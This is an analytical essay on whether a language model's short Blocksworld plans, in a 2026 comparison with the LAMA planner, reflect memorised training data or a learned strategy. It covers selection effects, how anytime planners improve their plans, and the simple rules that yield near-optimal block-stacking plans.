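# Whether language models' short plans reflect general planning or memorised training data

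## The Blocksworld comparison that raised the question

Blocksworld is a small puzzle that planning researchers have used since the early 1970s. Blocks sit on a table, loose or in towers, and a robot hand moves them one at a time. Each task gives a starting arrangement and a goal arrangement, and the solver has to find a plan, which is a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. The four actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The hand can lift only a block with nothing on top, so the order of the actions matters.

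Problems like this, with a known starting state and actions whose outcomes are certain, are called classical planning problems. Researchers write them in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, using two files. The domain file holds the rules (Blocksworld is a domain), and the task file holds the objects, initial state and goal of one problem. A public copy of files from the International Planning Competition of 2000, *Added IPC 2000 Blocks World example instances*, includes a task named BLOCKS-9-2. It starts with eight blocks in one tower and a ninth beside it, and the goal is a single tower of all nine in a different order. Katz and Domshlak (2010) report in *Implicit Abstraction Heuristics* that its shortest plan has 26 actions.

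*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, March 2026) compared a language model with a classical planner on 102 Blocksworld tasks from the competition. The planner solved more tasks. On the tasks both solved, however, the model's plans were often shorter, even when the planner had used all its allotted time to look for shorter ones. Göbel and colleagues took the model's shorter plans as a sign that it was recalling its training data.

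### How the two sides worked

The language model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from Anthropic. Göbel and colleagues chose it to limit costs and made no claim about the strongest models. They used it in two ways.

In the direct method, the model receives the full text of the domain and the task and returns a complete plan. A separate program then checks that every action is legal and that the plan ends with the goal satisfied. If the plan fails, the system clears the context and prompts the model again, without feedback on the error. The sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, is set to 0.2 so that a new attempt can differ from the last. Attempts continue until a plan passes or 180 seconds have elapsed.

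In the agentic method, the model works inside PyPDDLEngine, a simulator the team wrote for the study. The model can view the current state, list the legal actions, execute one action and see the resulting state, review its history, or reset to the start. A run ends when the simulator confirms a valid plan, when the 180 seconds run out, or when the model stops and declares the task unsolvable.

The classical planners were two configurations of LAMA, run in Fast Downward, a widely used planning program. LAMA-first stops when it finds a valid plan, while anytime LAMA finds one quickly and then keeps searching for shorter ones until time runs out. Both are satisficing planners, which means they accept any valid plan and don't guarantee the shortest. Göbel and colleagues considered LAMA-first the fair comparison because it also produces only one plan, and they included anytime LAMA as a benchmark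 for plan quality. Each of the four methods ran once on each task, with a limit of 180 seconds.

Both planner configurations solved 87 of the 102 tasks (85.3%) and ran out of time on the same 15. The direct method solved 65 (63.7%) and the agentic method 68 (66.7%), but the agentic method used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task, about 255,000 against 45,000. Six of the agentic method's failures were early exits, in which the model declared the task unsolvable. The direct method found valid plans for four of those six tasks, so those declarations were wrong.

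The language-model methods solved five of the 15 tasks on which both LAMA configurations timed out. Both methods solved one of these, the agentic method alone solved three, and the direct method alone solved one. The most notable is task 101, for which the agentic method returned a valid plan of 186 actions. Göbel and colleagues treat this result as an outlier, since one cannot tell from a single run whether it reflects ability or a lucky trajectory.

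### Plan lengths on the shared tasks

A method that solves only easy tasks will have a short average plan just because those tasks are easy. To avoid this, Göbel and colleagues compared plan lengths only on the 49 tasks that all four methods solved. They divided the tasks into groups by position in the competition's order and call these groups "blocks". Their "blocks 40–50" are the tasks at about the fortieth to fiftieth place in the list, not tasks with 40 to 50 wooden blocks.

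The table gives the mean number of actions in each group. The bottom row is calculated from the rows above, weighting each group by its number of tasks.

| Tasks, by position | Direct | Agentic | Anytime LAMA | LAMA-first | Co-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10 |
| 10–20 | 27.4 | 30.6 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 10 |
| 20–30 | 40.4 | 44.7 | 36.2 | 60.0 | 9 |
| 30–40 | 59.7 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 164.3 | 6 |
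| 40–50 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 92.6 | 197.1 | 7 |
| 50–60 | 99.5 | 124.5 | 144.5 | 215.5 | 4 |
| 70–80 | 139.3 | 139.3 | 136.7 | 142.0 | 3 |
| Mean per task | 51.0 | 55.0 | 58.3 | 96.6 | 49 |

The main finding was that both language-model methods produce shorter plans than anytime LAMA "across most co-solved difficulty blocks". This is only narrowly correct, since both methods beat anytime LAMA in four of the seven groups. Anytime LAMA wins clearly in the 20–30 group and narrowly in the 70–80 group. In the first group, it ties with the direct method and beats the agentic one.

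Averaged over the 49 co-solved tasks, the direct method's plans are 7.3 actions, or about an eighth, shorter than anytime LAMA's, and the agentic method's are 3.3 actions shorter. These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Half of the direct method's total reduction of some 360 actions comes from the four tasks in the 50–60 group. Each task was also run only once, so it is unclear how much plan lengths would vary between runs, a limitation that Göbel and colleagues acknowledge.

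The gap with LAMA-first is much larger, nearly 46 actions per task for the direct method, but it is less surprising because LAMA-first is a greedy search that returns the first plan it finds without shortening it. In the group 30–40, its plans were more than two and a half times as long as those anytime LAMA eventually found. If either gap needs explaining, it is the one with anytime LAMA.

### The argument for recall

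Göbel and colleagues first consider whether the time limit explains the result. Anytime LAMA starts from a greedy plan and improves it in rounds, and on harder tasks it may complete fewer rounds before time runs out. They think this is only a partial explanation, because the planner is designed to improve its plans. They then give four observations in support of recall: the model matched or beat Anytime LAMA despite having no mechanism for improving a plan; its plans were about as long without feedback as with it; it usually either produced a near-optimal plan or failed; and Blocksworld is among the most heavily documented domains in planning.

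The suggestion that the model remembers "near-optimal solution patterns" from its training, and does not work out its plans by search, covers two different possibilities. One is instance recall, in which the model reproduces all or most of a plan it saw in training for the same task or a nearly identical one. The other is a learned strategy, a general procedure for the domain that the model absorbed in training and can apply to tasks it has never seen. Similarly, a person who solves a Rubik's cube by a fixed method is neither searching nor reciting the solution to one particular scramble. Evidence that the model does not search, meaning that it does not compare alternative action sequences before answering, is therefore compatible with both instance recall and a learned strategy.

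The missing improvement mechanism is weak evidence because short Blocksworld plans don't have to come from shortening long ones. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up keeps a plan within a fixed number of actions per block, without any later improvement. LAMA-first's plans are long because its greedy search takes detours, which anytime LAMA then has to remove. A solver with a decent rule would never make those detours. A planner's design purpose is also a poor guide to how close it gets to the shortest plan in 180 seconds on a given task.

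Some indirect evidence suggests that the direct method did little searching of its own. On the tasks it failed, it made a median of 15 attempts, or about 12 seconds per attempt, including writing the plan. That left little time to set out and compare alternatives in text. This speed is equally consistent with instance recall and a learned strategy.

Göbel and colleagues' observation about feedback is weaker than it first looks, because the agentic plans are longer than the direct ones in six of the seven groups and equal in the remaining one. They describe the lengths as nearly identical in every group and argue that the agentic plans should be shorter if interaction were driving quality. The difference is under one action in the groups 30–40 and 40–50, and between 10 and 13% in each of the first three groups. In the group 50–60 it is 25%, with a mean of 99.5 actions for the direct method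 and 124.5 for the agentic one. That 25% gap comes from four tasks and could result from one bad run, but it is too large for the lengths in that group to be called nearly identical.

Agentic plans may be longer because a model that makes a poor move in the simulator and then undoes it can leave both actions in its plan unless it resets to the start. A model that writes the plan in one go and makes a comparable slip is more likely to produce an invalid plan, which the validator throws out. After each step, the simulator reports only whether the action was legal and what the state now is. It doesn't estimate the remaining distance to the goal or indicate whether a shorter route exists. Göbel and colleagues make much the same point elsewhere in their discussion, when they explain why interaction raised the success rate so little. Given such limited feedback, one should not expect interaction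 to shorten the plans, whether the model reasons or recalls.

The third observation matters most to their argument. They write that a human solver of middling skill might find a valid but clumsy plan and then improve it with effort, whereas the model either produces a near-optimal plan or fails to find a valid one with either method. This is partly a result of the protocol, because both methods stopped at the first valid plan and so gave the model no chance to improve a clumsy one.

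The second half of the claim can be checked against the published counts. Of the 87 tasks that the planner solved, 49 also fell to both language-model methods. Adding the five successes on the remaining 15 tasks gives this breakdown of all 102:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both methods solved it | 50 |
| Direct method only | 15 |
| Agentic method only | 18 |
| Neither | 19 |

In 33 cases, the same model found a valid plan with one method but not the other. The pattern is clearer without the first twenty tasks, which every method solved. Of the other 82, the direct method solved 45 and the agentic method solved 48, including 30 that both solved. If success with one method were independent of success with the other, both would be expected to solve about 26 of the same tasks.

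That small overlap is hard to reconcile with a model that either has a task's solution memorised or lacks it, because a memorised plan should help both methods. The number of attempts is also hard to reconcile with such a model. On the tasks that the direct method solved, the median was two attempts, so the first plan was invalid for at least half of them. Recall could still explain these results if the memory is imperfect, or if the agentic runs failed for other reasons, such as stopping early or running out of time. But that explanation no longer separates sharply between having and not having the solution, and it looks much like a general procedure carried out with occasional errors.

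A learned strategy predicts most of what Göbel and colleagues observed. A model that applies a sound rule will write short plans without any improvement step. It will apply much the same rule inside a simulator, usually producing plans of similar length. Its errors will mostly be bookkeeping slips, such as losing track of which block sits on which. In the direct method, such a slip makes the plan invalid rather than long, so most outputs will be either short plans or failures. The chance of at least one slip grows with the number of actions, which would explain why success was complete in the first two groups and declined from the third onward. Memory for a text also gets worse as the text gets longer, so the decline is consistent with both recall and a learned strategy.

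*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) also supports this reading of the gap between success and failure. They found that Gemini 3 Pro similarly jumped from optimal plans to outright failure on tasks they had generated themselves, for which no published plan is likely to exist.

The last observation, that Blocksworld is so well documented, shows that a language model could have memorised plans for it. The competition's tasks have been public for 25 years, and the model's training data very probably included some of them. But the data will also have included textbooks, lecture notes and program code that explain how to solve Blocksworld in general, and these would teach a strategy. Good documentation does not show that the training data contained near-optimal plans for these 102 tasks, and Göbel and colleagues do not present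 any such plans.

Göbel and colleagues also cite outside evidence that success on Blocksworld falls to near zero when researchers replace the action names with unfamiliar words. This was true of earlier models, but *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) had already reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 52.8% of such renamed tasks, against 97.8% of the ordinary ones. Göbel and colleagues did not test Haiku 4.5, the model whose plans they were explaining, on renamed tasks.

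The paper is more cautious about the recall explanation than summaries of it usually are. It says the explanation "cannot be confirmed without controlled experiments varying domain familiarity", and lists tests across domains with different amounts of training-data coverage as a next step. Its conclusion says only that Blocksworld performance "may reflect training-data recall rather than generalisable planning". This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the plan lengths give little reason to favour it over a learned strategy, and the mismatch between the two methods' successes is some evidence against its simplest form.

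### What selection does to the lengths

Restricting the comparison to co-solved tasks prevents a method from looking efficient just because it skipped the hard tasks. It does not make the remaining tasks representative, because the language-model methods failed most often, so their failures largely determined which tasks were excluded.

The group 70–80 shows how strong this effect can be. The planner solved seven tasks there, and LAMA-first's plans for them averaged 281 actions. Only three of the seven were in the co-solved set, and their plans averaged 142 actions, so plans for the other four must have averaged about 386. The three co-solved tasks were much easier than their place in the list suggests, and all four methods returned plans of nearly the same length for them.

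Selection can also disadvantage the planner. In the 50–60 group, anytime LAMA averaged 144.5 actions on the four co-solved tasks and, by subtraction, about 129 on the other six. LAMA-first averaged 215.5 on the four and 227 on the six. Göbel and colleagues adopted LAMA-first's plan length as their measure of difficulty. By that measure the four co-solved tasks were if anything slightly easier, yet anytime LAMA's plans for them were longer. Four tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion, but these four account for half of the direct method's overall advantage.

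A second kind of selection operates within each task, through the retries. The direct method discards every invalid plan and keeps the first valid one. Long plans contain more actions that can go wrong, so the validator will tend to let short plans through. The size of the effect is open to a rough calculation, which is not in the study. Suppose that the model gets each action right with probability 1 − e, independently of the others. A plan of length L then survives validation with probability

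(1 − e)^L.

Suppose further that on some task the model is equally likely to write a plan of 60 actions or one of 80, and that e is 0.02. The 60-action plan survives with probability 0.98^60, about 0.30, and the 80-action plan with probability 0.98^80, about 0.20. Among the plans that pass, roughly 60% are therefore the shorter kind, and the mean length of an accepted plan is

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 68.

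The mean of what the model writes is 70. Validation has taken off two actions without any improvement in the model's planning.

An error rate of 2% per action is about right for this study. A median of two attempts implies that a typical solved task had a chance of success between 0.29 and 0.5 on each attempt. For a plan of 51 actions, the direct method's average, that corresponds to an error rate between about 1.4% and 2.4% per action. Real errors are not independent and tasks differ, so the figure is only a guide.

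Filtering through retries gives the direct method a small, real advantage in plan length, but it does not explain the larger gaps. For small e, it reduces the mean by roughly e times the variance of the candidate lengths (in the example, 0.02 × 100 = 2). In the group 30–40, the direct method's lead over anytime LAMA is 3.6 actions, and a moderate spread among the candidates could account for a good part of it. In the group 50–60, the lead is 45 actions. For filtering alone to produce that lead at e = 0.02, the candidates for a single task would need a standard deviation of around 47 actions, which seems implausible for one model sampling the same prompt at a low temperature.

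The agentic method has a different kind of filter, its time limit. Its 186-action plan for task 101 took between 108 and 136 seconds, or 0.6 to 0.7 seconds per action. At that pace, a run has time for between 250 and 310 actions, including any that the model abandons by resetting. LAMA-first's mean plan length in the group 80–90 was 380. An agentic run with a plan that long would have run out of time and been counted as a failure.

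An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025), tested nine language models on 20 Blocksworld tasks from the 2000 competition. Three models that reason at length before answering solved all 20, so their averages cover every task. Plans averaged 18.5 actions for o3-mini, 19.3 for o1 and 20.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Anytime LAMA, with 600 seconds per task, averaged 26.9. At least on small tasks, then, the models' shorter plans can't be explained by hard tasks missing from their averages.

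### Were the planner's plans as short as they should have been?

The remaining possibility is that the reference lengths were inaccurate. Göbel and colleagues call anytime LAMA's lengths a "near-optimised lower bound", but a small language model went below them in four of the seven groups, so they are not a reliable lower bound. The smaller tasks can be checked against Katz and Domshlak, who list the optimal length, the smallest possible number of actions, for 30 Blocksworld tasks from the 2000 competition with between 4 and 14 blocks. These are probably the first three groups in Göbel and colleagues' comparison. They say that they kept the original order, but the match depends on that order being the competition's numbering from the smallest task upwards.

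On that assumption, the optimal plans average 12.2 actions in the first group, 24.6 in the second and 35.8 in the third. The direct method's plans averaged 14.0, 27.4 and 40.4 actions, which would make them roughly 10 to 16% longer than necessary. The 40.4 average covers nine of the ten tasks. "Near-optimal" is a fair but slightly generous description of these results.

Anytime LAMA's results are odder. In the third group it averaged 36.4 actions over all ten tasks, almost exactly the optimum. In the second group, where the tasks are smaller, it averaged 37.6 against an optimum of 24.6, which is more than 50% too long. In the first group it did not improve on LAMA-first at all. One would expect it to do best on the smallest tasks, where it has the most time to finish improving its plans. These small tasks are not demanding. In tests by Katz and Domshlak, an unguided search found optimal plans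 for every task of up to eight blocks in under three seconds, and for the nine-block tasks in under 40. Eight of the ten tasks in the second group would be of that size.

In the 2026 figures, LAMA-first's plans average 14.0 actions on the first ten tasks and 39.8 on the next ten, or 26.9 over all twenty. In the 2025 study, Goebel and Zips report the same average, 26.9, for anytime LAMA after 600 seconds on their 20 Blocksworld tasks. The optimal mean for the twenty smallest competition tasks is 18.4, almost the same as o3-mini's 18.5. If the two studies used the same twenty tasks, the 2025 figure for LAMA appears to be the average for its first plans, without later improvements. Something similar may have happened on some of the easy tasks in 2026, for instance if the evaluation script read the wrong one of the several plan files that an anytime planner writes.

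This conjecture is based on matching averages and could be wrong. If anytime LAMA reached the optimum in the first two groups, its mean over the 49 co-solved tasks would fall from 58.3 to 55.3. The agentic method's lead would almost disappear, and both language-model methods would beat the planner in three of the seven groups instead of four. The direct method would still lead by about four actions per task, almost all of it from the 11 tasks in the groups 40–50 and 50–60. Rerunning anytime LAMA on the first twenty tasks, at 180 seconds each, would take an hour.

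## How an anytime planner arrives at its plan length

A misread plan file could explain the odd averages for the smallest tasks, but not the long plans that anytime LAMA returned for larger ones. The length of those plans depends on how the planner searches, and the length it reaches by the time limit may be close to the optimum or far from it.

### From the task file to a first plan

LAMA won the satisficing track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes how it works. A translator first finds groups of facts in the PDDL task of which only one can be true at a time, such as "A is on B" and "A is on the table", and replaces each group with a single variable. In Blocksworld, a block's position can become one variable, whose values are the table, the hand and each of the other blocks. A second program works out how each variable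 can change and which actions apply in which states.

The search then starts from the initial state. It repeatedly picks a state and expands it by generating every state one action away. Two heuristics, quick estimates of the remaining distance to the goal, determine which state it picks next.

The relaxed-plan heuristic, which LAMA takes from the earlier planner FF, solves an easier version of the task in which actions never make anything false. Suppose block A sits on block B and the goal is to have B on A. The real plan has four actions: unstack A, put it down, pick up B, and stack B on A. In the relaxed version, the hand still counts as empty after it lifts A, so the plan can skip putting A down, and the heuristic estimates three actions.

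The other heuristic counts landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. In the same example, "the hand holds B" is a landmark. The estimate is n − m + k, where n is the number of known landmarks in the task, m is the number the current path has achieved, and k is the number of those m that must become true again later.

Both heuristics also mark some actions as preferred, either because they appear in the relaxed plan or because they achieve a landmark that is due next. LAMA keeps separate queues for states reached by preferred actions. Whenever it finds a state with a better estimate than any before, it raises the priority of these queues by 1,000, so the next 1,000 states come from them.

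LAMA computes a state's estimate only when it expands the state, and until then it queues the state with its parent's estimate. This makes the search faster but less precise. When the hand holds a block, putting it on the table and stacking it on any free tower have the same value in the queue, and they differ only in whether LAMA marks them as preferred actions. A block placed on the wrong tower has to move again later.

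The first search is a greedy best-first search. It always takes the state with the lowest estimate, regardless of how many actions led to it, so it does not penalise long detours.

### The improvement loop

Once it has a plan, anytime LAMA switches to weighted A*, which also takes into account the actions already used. It expands the state with the smallest value of

f = g + w·h,

where g is the number of actions on the best known path to the state, h is the heuristic estimate and w is a weight of at least 1. Take one state with g = 10 and h = 6, and another with g = 2 and h = 12. With w = 5 their values are 40 and 62, so the search continues from the first state, which looks closer to the goal. With w = 1 the values are 16 and 14, and the search goes back to the second, which may lead to a shorter plan overall. A high weight gives plans quickly, and a low weight gives shorter plans but usually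 requires far more states.

If h never overestimates the true distance, weighted A* finds a plan at most w times as long as the optimal one, as Richter, Thayer and Ruml (2010) explain in *The Joy of Forgetting*. This guarantee doesn't apply to LAMA, because its heuristics can overestimate. Even with w = 1, the first plan LAMA finds may not be optimal.

Fast Downward's developers give the exact settings of the 2011 version in the issue-tracker thread *FF/LM synergy is (at least sometimes) much slower than using the two heuristics independently* (malte, 2010). When every action costs one, as in Blocksworld, the planner runs a greedy search followed by weighted A* with w = 5, 3, 2 and 1, then repeats the last search. If one search finds nothing, the planner moves on to the next. Each search discards any path that is already as long as the best plan so far. LAMA-first is the first search in this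 sequence and, as expected, solved the same 87 tasks as the full sequence in the study by Göbel and colleagues.

Every search in the sequence starts again from the initial state. A search that continues from where it stopped tends to stay near the goal it has just reached, because the states there have low estimates, so it improves the end of the plan and leaves the beginning unchanged. Richter and colleagues show this with a task in which a two-armed robot carries 42 balls to another room. The first plan had 165 actions because the robot carried one ball at a time. Three methods that continued their searches shortened it to 161 actions within 15 seconds and found nothing better in the remaining 29 minutes. The restarting method changed the plan from its first action and reached the optimum of 125 in under a second.

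The loop can also work well in Blocksworld. *The Joy of Forgetting*, a talk on the same method by Richter, Thayer and Ruml (2009), gives the successive plan lengths for competition task 11-2, which has 11 blocks: 72, 50, 46, 36 and 34. The final plan is less than half as long as the first and matches the optimal length that Katz and Domshlak list for the task.

### Why the loop can stall

Time is the most obvious limit, because the low-weight searches that produce the short plans come last and take longest. In the ball-carrying task, the restarting method had expanded 1,142 states when it found its first plan and 16,919 when it found the optimal one. LAMA's designers also expected a longer run. The 2011 competition rules allowed 1,800 seconds per task (García-Olaya, Jiménez and Linares López, *The 2011 International Planning Competition*, 2011), ten times the limit in the language-model study.

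Seven blocks can form 65,990 Blocksworld states, counting those with a block in the hand, while twenty can form more than 10^20. With seven blocks, the w = 1 search can go through every state that might lead to a shorter plan, and should need only seconds. Lack of time therefore can't explain why anytime LAMA missed the probable optimum on the ten easiest tasks. This supports the suspicion that its figures for those tasks are the lengths of first plans.

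The loop can also end early if the planner runs out of memory, since weighted A* stores the states it generates. Memory was probably not the main constraint here, because Göbel and colleagues ran the planner for three minutes on a machine with 128 GB.

The heuristics cause a more specific problem in Blocksworld. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) mathematically analyses an ideal relaxed-plan heuristic, one that always finds the shortest relaxed plan. In the four-action Blocksworld with a robot hand, this heuristic has local minima, which are states where every way forward looks worse before it looks better. A search may have to go arbitrarily far to escape them. A version of Blocksworld without the hand has no such minima, and FF is much more efficient there. LAMA only approximates the ideal heuristic, and its landmark heuristic and preferred actions can help it escape local minima.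 Still, the result shows that the hand, seemingly a minor detail of the encoding, makes the domain much harder for this kind of planner.

The loop can stop finding shorter plans even when they exist. In a paper in *Proceedings of the 8th Workshop on Heuristics and Search for Domain-independent Planning* (Benton, Bryce and colleagues, 2016), Endo, Asai and Fukunaga ran the 2011 version of LAMA for 15 minutes with 2 GB of memory on tasks from many domains, then compared several ways of spending another 15 minutes. In Blocksworld, running LAMA for longer did not shorten the plans at all, but a method that reworked short stretches of the finished plans reduced their total length to 78.5% of what it had been. LAMA's plans after the first 15 minutes were therefore at least 27% longer overall than they needed to be. The experiment does not separate the effect of the memory limit from that of the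 heuristics.

### Testing the "near-optimised lower bound"

Göbel and colleagues report mean plan lengths for both LAMA configurations over all the tasks the planners solved. They write that the two "bracket the plausible plan-length range", with LAMA-first as an upper bound and anytime LAMA as a "near-optimised lower bound". The table compares these lengths with a simple ceiling that is not in their paper. Unstacking and rebuilding everything takes at most four actions per block, two to take it down and two to put it in place. If the 102 tasks follow the competition's numbering, which runs from 4 blocks to 50, the largest task in each group has a known size and therefore a known ceiling.

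| Tasks, by position | Solved | LAMA-first | Anytime LAMA | Reduction | Reduction in % | Ceiling for the largest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10–20 | 10 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 2.2 | 6 | 40 |
| 20–30 | 10 | 61.6 | 36.4 | 25.2 | 41 | 56 |
| 30–40 | 10 | 146.4 | 64.8 | 81.6 | 56 | 76 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 199.2 | 106.8 | 92.4 | 46 | 96 |
| 50–60 | 10 | 222.4 | 135.4 | 87.0 | 39 | 116 |
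| 60–70 | 10 | 253.8 | 207.2 | 46.6 | 18 | 136 |
| 70–80 | 7 | 281.4 | 228.3 | 53.1 | 19 | 156 |
| 80–90 | 7 | 380.0 | 328.0 | 52.0 | 14 | 176 |
| 90–100 | 3 | 484.0 | 374.7 | 109.3 | 23 | 196 |

The length of any valid plan is an upper bound on the optimal length, because an optimal plan cannot be longer. The term "lower bound" is therefore wrong in principle, since a lower bound would need a proof that no shorter plan exists. LAMA-first and anytime LAMA give two upper bounds, and the optimum is at or below the smaller one.

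"Near-optimised" is accurate only for some groups, such as 20–30, where anytime LAMA came close to the probable optimum. From the 40–50 group onwards, its mean plan length exceeds the maximum number of actions needed to unstack everything and start again, even for the largest task in the group. In the last group, its plans average 374.7 actions, while starting again would take at most 196.

Göbel and colleagues describe the reduction as growing from 2.2 actions to 109.3, but it does not grow steadily. It rises to 92.4 in the group 40–50, then falls to about half that before reaching 109.3 in the last group, which has only three tasks. As a percentage, the reduction peaks earlier, at 56%, and is between 14 and 23% from the sixtieth task onwards. This fits the time-limit explanation that Göbel and colleagues consider.

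A large reduction is poor evidence that the final plan is near-optimal, because it depends just as much on how bad the first plan was. Cutting 25.2 actions in the 20–30 group left almost nothing to remove, while cutting 109.3 in the last group left at least 178 that could still be removed. A reduction of zero is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the first plan was optimal or that the loop failed to improve it.

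In the 40–50 and 50–60 groups, which account for most of the language model's lead, the planner's average plan is longer than one a very simple procedure would produce. The language model could therefore find shorter plans in these groups without having memorised solutions or being unusually good at planning.

### Better yardsticks

The best reference is a proven optimal length. A* can find one if its heuristic never overestimates the number of steps left, but in Blocksworld general-purpose searches like this soon run out of time or memory as blocks are added. A solver written only for Blocksworld can handle more blocks. No block moves more than twice in an optimal plan, so the solver mainly has to decide which blocks must go to the table before they reach their final position.

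Anytime LAMA can itself prove optimality on small tasks. If one of its weighted searches runs through all the states within the bound and finds no plan, the best plan so far is optimal. The program does not yet stop when this happens, but *Remove continue_on_fail option in iterated search*, a July 2026 tracker entry by the user simon, lists automatic stopping as a change the developers still want to make. For now, someone would have to search the planner's logs to find the tasks on which this happened.

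When proving a plan optimal is infeasible, checking for obvious ways to shorten it by post-processing takes little computation. The simplest methods delete actions that the rest of the plan does not need. In the Blocksworld tests by Endo and colleagues, one such method cut the total length to 87.8% of the original. Their own method, which achieved the 78.5%, takes a window of consecutive actions and runs an optimal search from the state at its start to the state at its end. If the result is shorter, it replaces the window. The method begins with windows that use many actions to cover a small estimated distance, and it spends at most three minutes on each.

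Ambite and Knoblock (2011) built a whole planner on a similar idea in *Planning by Rewriting*. It quickly produces any valid plan, then applies rules that replace parts of the plan with better ones. This approach suits domains where finding a plan is easy but finding the best one is hard, and they count Blocksworld among these. Because both methods make local changes, they can stop at a plan that is still too long but that no small change improves.

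Post-processing anytime LAMA's plans could eliminate the language model's lead. If window replanning shortened the plans for the co-solved tasks by the same proportion as in the 2016 tests, their average would drop from 58.3 actions to about 46, below the direct method's 51.0. This estimate is rough because the tasks, hardware and time limits differ, and only running the test would confirm it.

More recent planners would also make a harder test. Fast Downward Stone Soup, which runs several search methods one after another, won the satisficing track in 2018, according to a description of a later version by Buechner, Christen and colleagues (2023). But adding techniques does not always help. *Consolidating LAMA with Best-First Width Search* (2024) reports that a straightforward combination of LAMA with another strong planner was worse than either alone, and that removing parts of the combination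 made it much faster. Success across many domains doesn't guarantee short plans in Blocksworld, so it would be sensible to run more than one planner and keep the shortest plan for each task.

The planning competitions combine plan length and success in a single quality score. For each task, the score is the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of the planner's plan, or zero if the planner found none. A planner's total is the sum of its scores over all tasks. For task 11-2, with a best known length of 34, LAMA's first plan of 72 actions would score 34/72, or 0.47. The plan of 46 would score 0.74, the plan of 36 would score 0.94, and the last plan, of 34, would score 1. A plan that scores 1 matches the best known plan but may not be optimal.

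The competition deliberately gives unsolved tasks a score of zero. Richter and colleagues warn that comparing quality only on tasks that every method solved favours methods that solve fewer tasks but find better plans, and that breadth-first search would then look superior. Göbel and colleagues made this kind of comparison. In a two-way comparison under the competition's rule, the direct method could score at most 65, one point for each task it solved. Anytime LAMA would get 24 points from tasks that only it solved and would need to average only 0.65 on the 63 shared tasks to tie, so it would very probably win. The score is therefore suited to judging which planner is more useful, but measuring how close a plan is to the optimum requires the ratio for each task.

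A single cut-off also does not show whether the planner was still improving. Richter and colleagues plotted average quality against time for up to 30 minutes. Plan length in Blocksworld could be plotted the same way without additional runs, since the planner records each better plan as it finds it. A curve that is still falling at 180 seconds would show that the time limit matters. A flat curve would be harder to interpret, because LAMA's Blocksworld plans in the 2016 experiment had stopped getting shorter while more than a fifth of their length could still be removed.

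## Short Blocksworld plans from simple rules

Anytime LAMA has to search for short plans because it works from the domain file alone and has no special method for blocks. A solver with a simple rule for stacking blocks can produce a fairly short plan straight away, even for a new task. Planning researchers worked out several such rules in the 1990s and how much longer than the shortest plan the resulting plans can be.

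### Why the shortest plan is hard to find

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, analysed a version of the puzzle in which each move takes a block from one position to another. In versions with a robot hand, each such move takes two actions, lifting the block and setting it down, so a plan of 10 moves corresponds to 20 actions.

A block is "in place" if it and everything beneath it are already where the goal requires. Such blocks never need to move. Every other block has to move at least once but never needs more than two moves, because it can go to the table first and to its final position later. The length of the shortest plan therefore depends on how many blocks need that extra stop on the table.

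The extra stops come from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A sits on C and B sits on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither block can go directly to its final position, because the other is in the way. One of them has to go to the table first, and it doesn't matter which. A block can also be deadlocked by itself. If A sits on B, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, then A has to come off before B can move, but A can't reach its final position until B is on C.

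In larger tasks the deadlocks overlap, so moving one block to the table can break several of them. A shortest plan breaks them all with the fewest such moves, and Gupta and Nau proved that finding one is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, deleting as few arrows as possible from a network so that no route along the remaining arrows leads back to its start. They turn any such network into a Blocksworld task in which breaking all the deadlocks with k blocks corresponds to deleting k arrows. A fast way to find shortest plans for every Blocksworld task would therefore also give a fast way to solve the network problem and a huge class of other problems for which no fast method is known.

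This was not obvious at the time. When Gupta and Nau asked several prominent planning researchers how to find shortest plans for fully specified goals, some thought the problem was obviously easy and others obviously difficult. Blocksworld was also famous for another difficulty, in which achieving one part of the goal undoes another. In the best-known example, C sits on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is A on B on C. A solver that first puts A on B has to take it off again to get B onto C. But this task contains no deadlock, and a simple rule solves it in three moves, putting C on the table, B on C and then A on B. Gupta and Nau proved that the same rule finds a shortest plan for every task without deadlocks, in time that grows at most with the cube of the task's size.

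Choosing the wrong block to break a deadlock often adds few moves to a plan. Gupta and Nau give a task with 13 blocks in which one block, J, belongs to three deadlocks, while A, D and G belong to two each. A, D and G each have a deadlock of their own, so they have to go to the table whatever happens to J, and moving them also frees J. The shortest plan takes 15 moves and doesn't put J on the table. Moving J there looks like the best choice because it is in three deadlocks, but any plan that does so needs at least 16 moves. Taking every tower apart and starting again would take 18.

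### Three procedures that do not search

In *Blocks World Revisited*, Slaney and Thiébaux compare three procedures for writing near-optimal plans. A task with five blocks shows how they differ. At the start, A is on B, D is on E, and C is on the table by itself. The goal is a tower of C, B, A and D, from bottom to top, with E still on the table. Only C and E are already in place.

The simplest procedure, which Slaney and Thiébaux call Unstack-Stack, puts every misplaced block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. It moves A and D to the table, then puts B on C, A on B and D on A. This takes five moves, or ten actions, which is one move more than necessary because D could have stayed on E until A was on B.

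GN1, named after Gupta and Nau, avoids some of these wasted moves. Whenever a block can go directly to its final position, GN1 moves it there. Otherwise, it picks any misplaced block with nothing on top and moves it to the table. In the example, no block can go directly to its final position at first, so GN1 picks A or D. If it picks A, it can then put B on C, A on B and D on A, for a total of four moves. If it picks D, it still has to move A to the table, and the plan has five moves.

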